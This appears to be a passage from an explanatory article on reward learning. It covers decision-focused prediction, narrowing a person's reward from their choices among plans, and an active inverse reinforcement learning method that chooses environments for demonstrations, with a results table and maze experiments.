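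A poorly determined prediction doesn't always lead to worse decisions. When Xu and colleagues relaxed a limit on investment portfolios, the methods had similar regret even though their prediction errors differed by up to a factor of seven. On an energy-storage problem, SPO+ did best only when the task changed the most.

### One environment or many

A person's reward may be fixed, so the variety has to come from the choices they face. After the person chooses B from the first three plans, choosing F over B raises the lower limit on p from 0 to 0.17. Choosing B over plan D, which scores 0.8 on speed and 0.5 on safety, lowers the upper limit from 0.4 to 0.38. Each additional decision narrows the range of wrong estimates that have zero regret. With enough variety, learning to decide well and learning the reward become the same task, except for changes to the reward, such as scaling, that don't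 affect any decision.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) lets the learner choose the environments in which an expert gives demonstrations. The method first goes through all the available environments in turn, then picks the one where the expert's behaviour depends most strongly on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After the first phase, the bound on the worst loss falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments. In an environment that wasn't available for training, parts of the reward that affected none of the training environments can cause additional loss, which more demonstrations in the training environments cannot reduce.

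The next table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. The training environments either all differed from each other to a similar degree or included some that were much alike and some outliers.

| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Actions copied from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
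| Reward learned in each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward learned in chosen environments | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| The same, without the first phase | 2.9 | 12.6 |

A reward learned in one environment did worse than copying the expert's actions, so learning a reward doesn't guarantee better transfer. Nearly all of the improvement in the first column came from variety, and choosing the environments helped substantially only in the second column.

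In a test with 100 mazes, the method without the first phase needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that all the ordinary squares had the same reward. The experts in these tests were simulated, and the method was given the noise level of their choices.

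If the available decisions will stay the same, a transferable reward is not worth the extra demonstrations, because two correct answers are enough to identify plan B. If designers know where they will use the reward, they can tailor it to that setting. For example, Ellis and colleagues recommend comparing candidate rewards on trajectories from the real robot, even when people judge only simulated trajectories.

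Broader training can also make current decisions worse if the reward model is too simple, as it is for the person who also values comfort. But contradictions between that person's choices show that the model is missing an attribute, and this might never become apparent from choices in one environment.

When the later uses of a learned reward are unknown, a system can keep the whole range of rewards that fit the data, as it does when it chooses questions by regret. If plan F then becomes available, the system has a reason to ask the person whether they prefer F or B. A system that kept only p = 0.1 would calculate no regret from choosing B, so it would choose B without asking.
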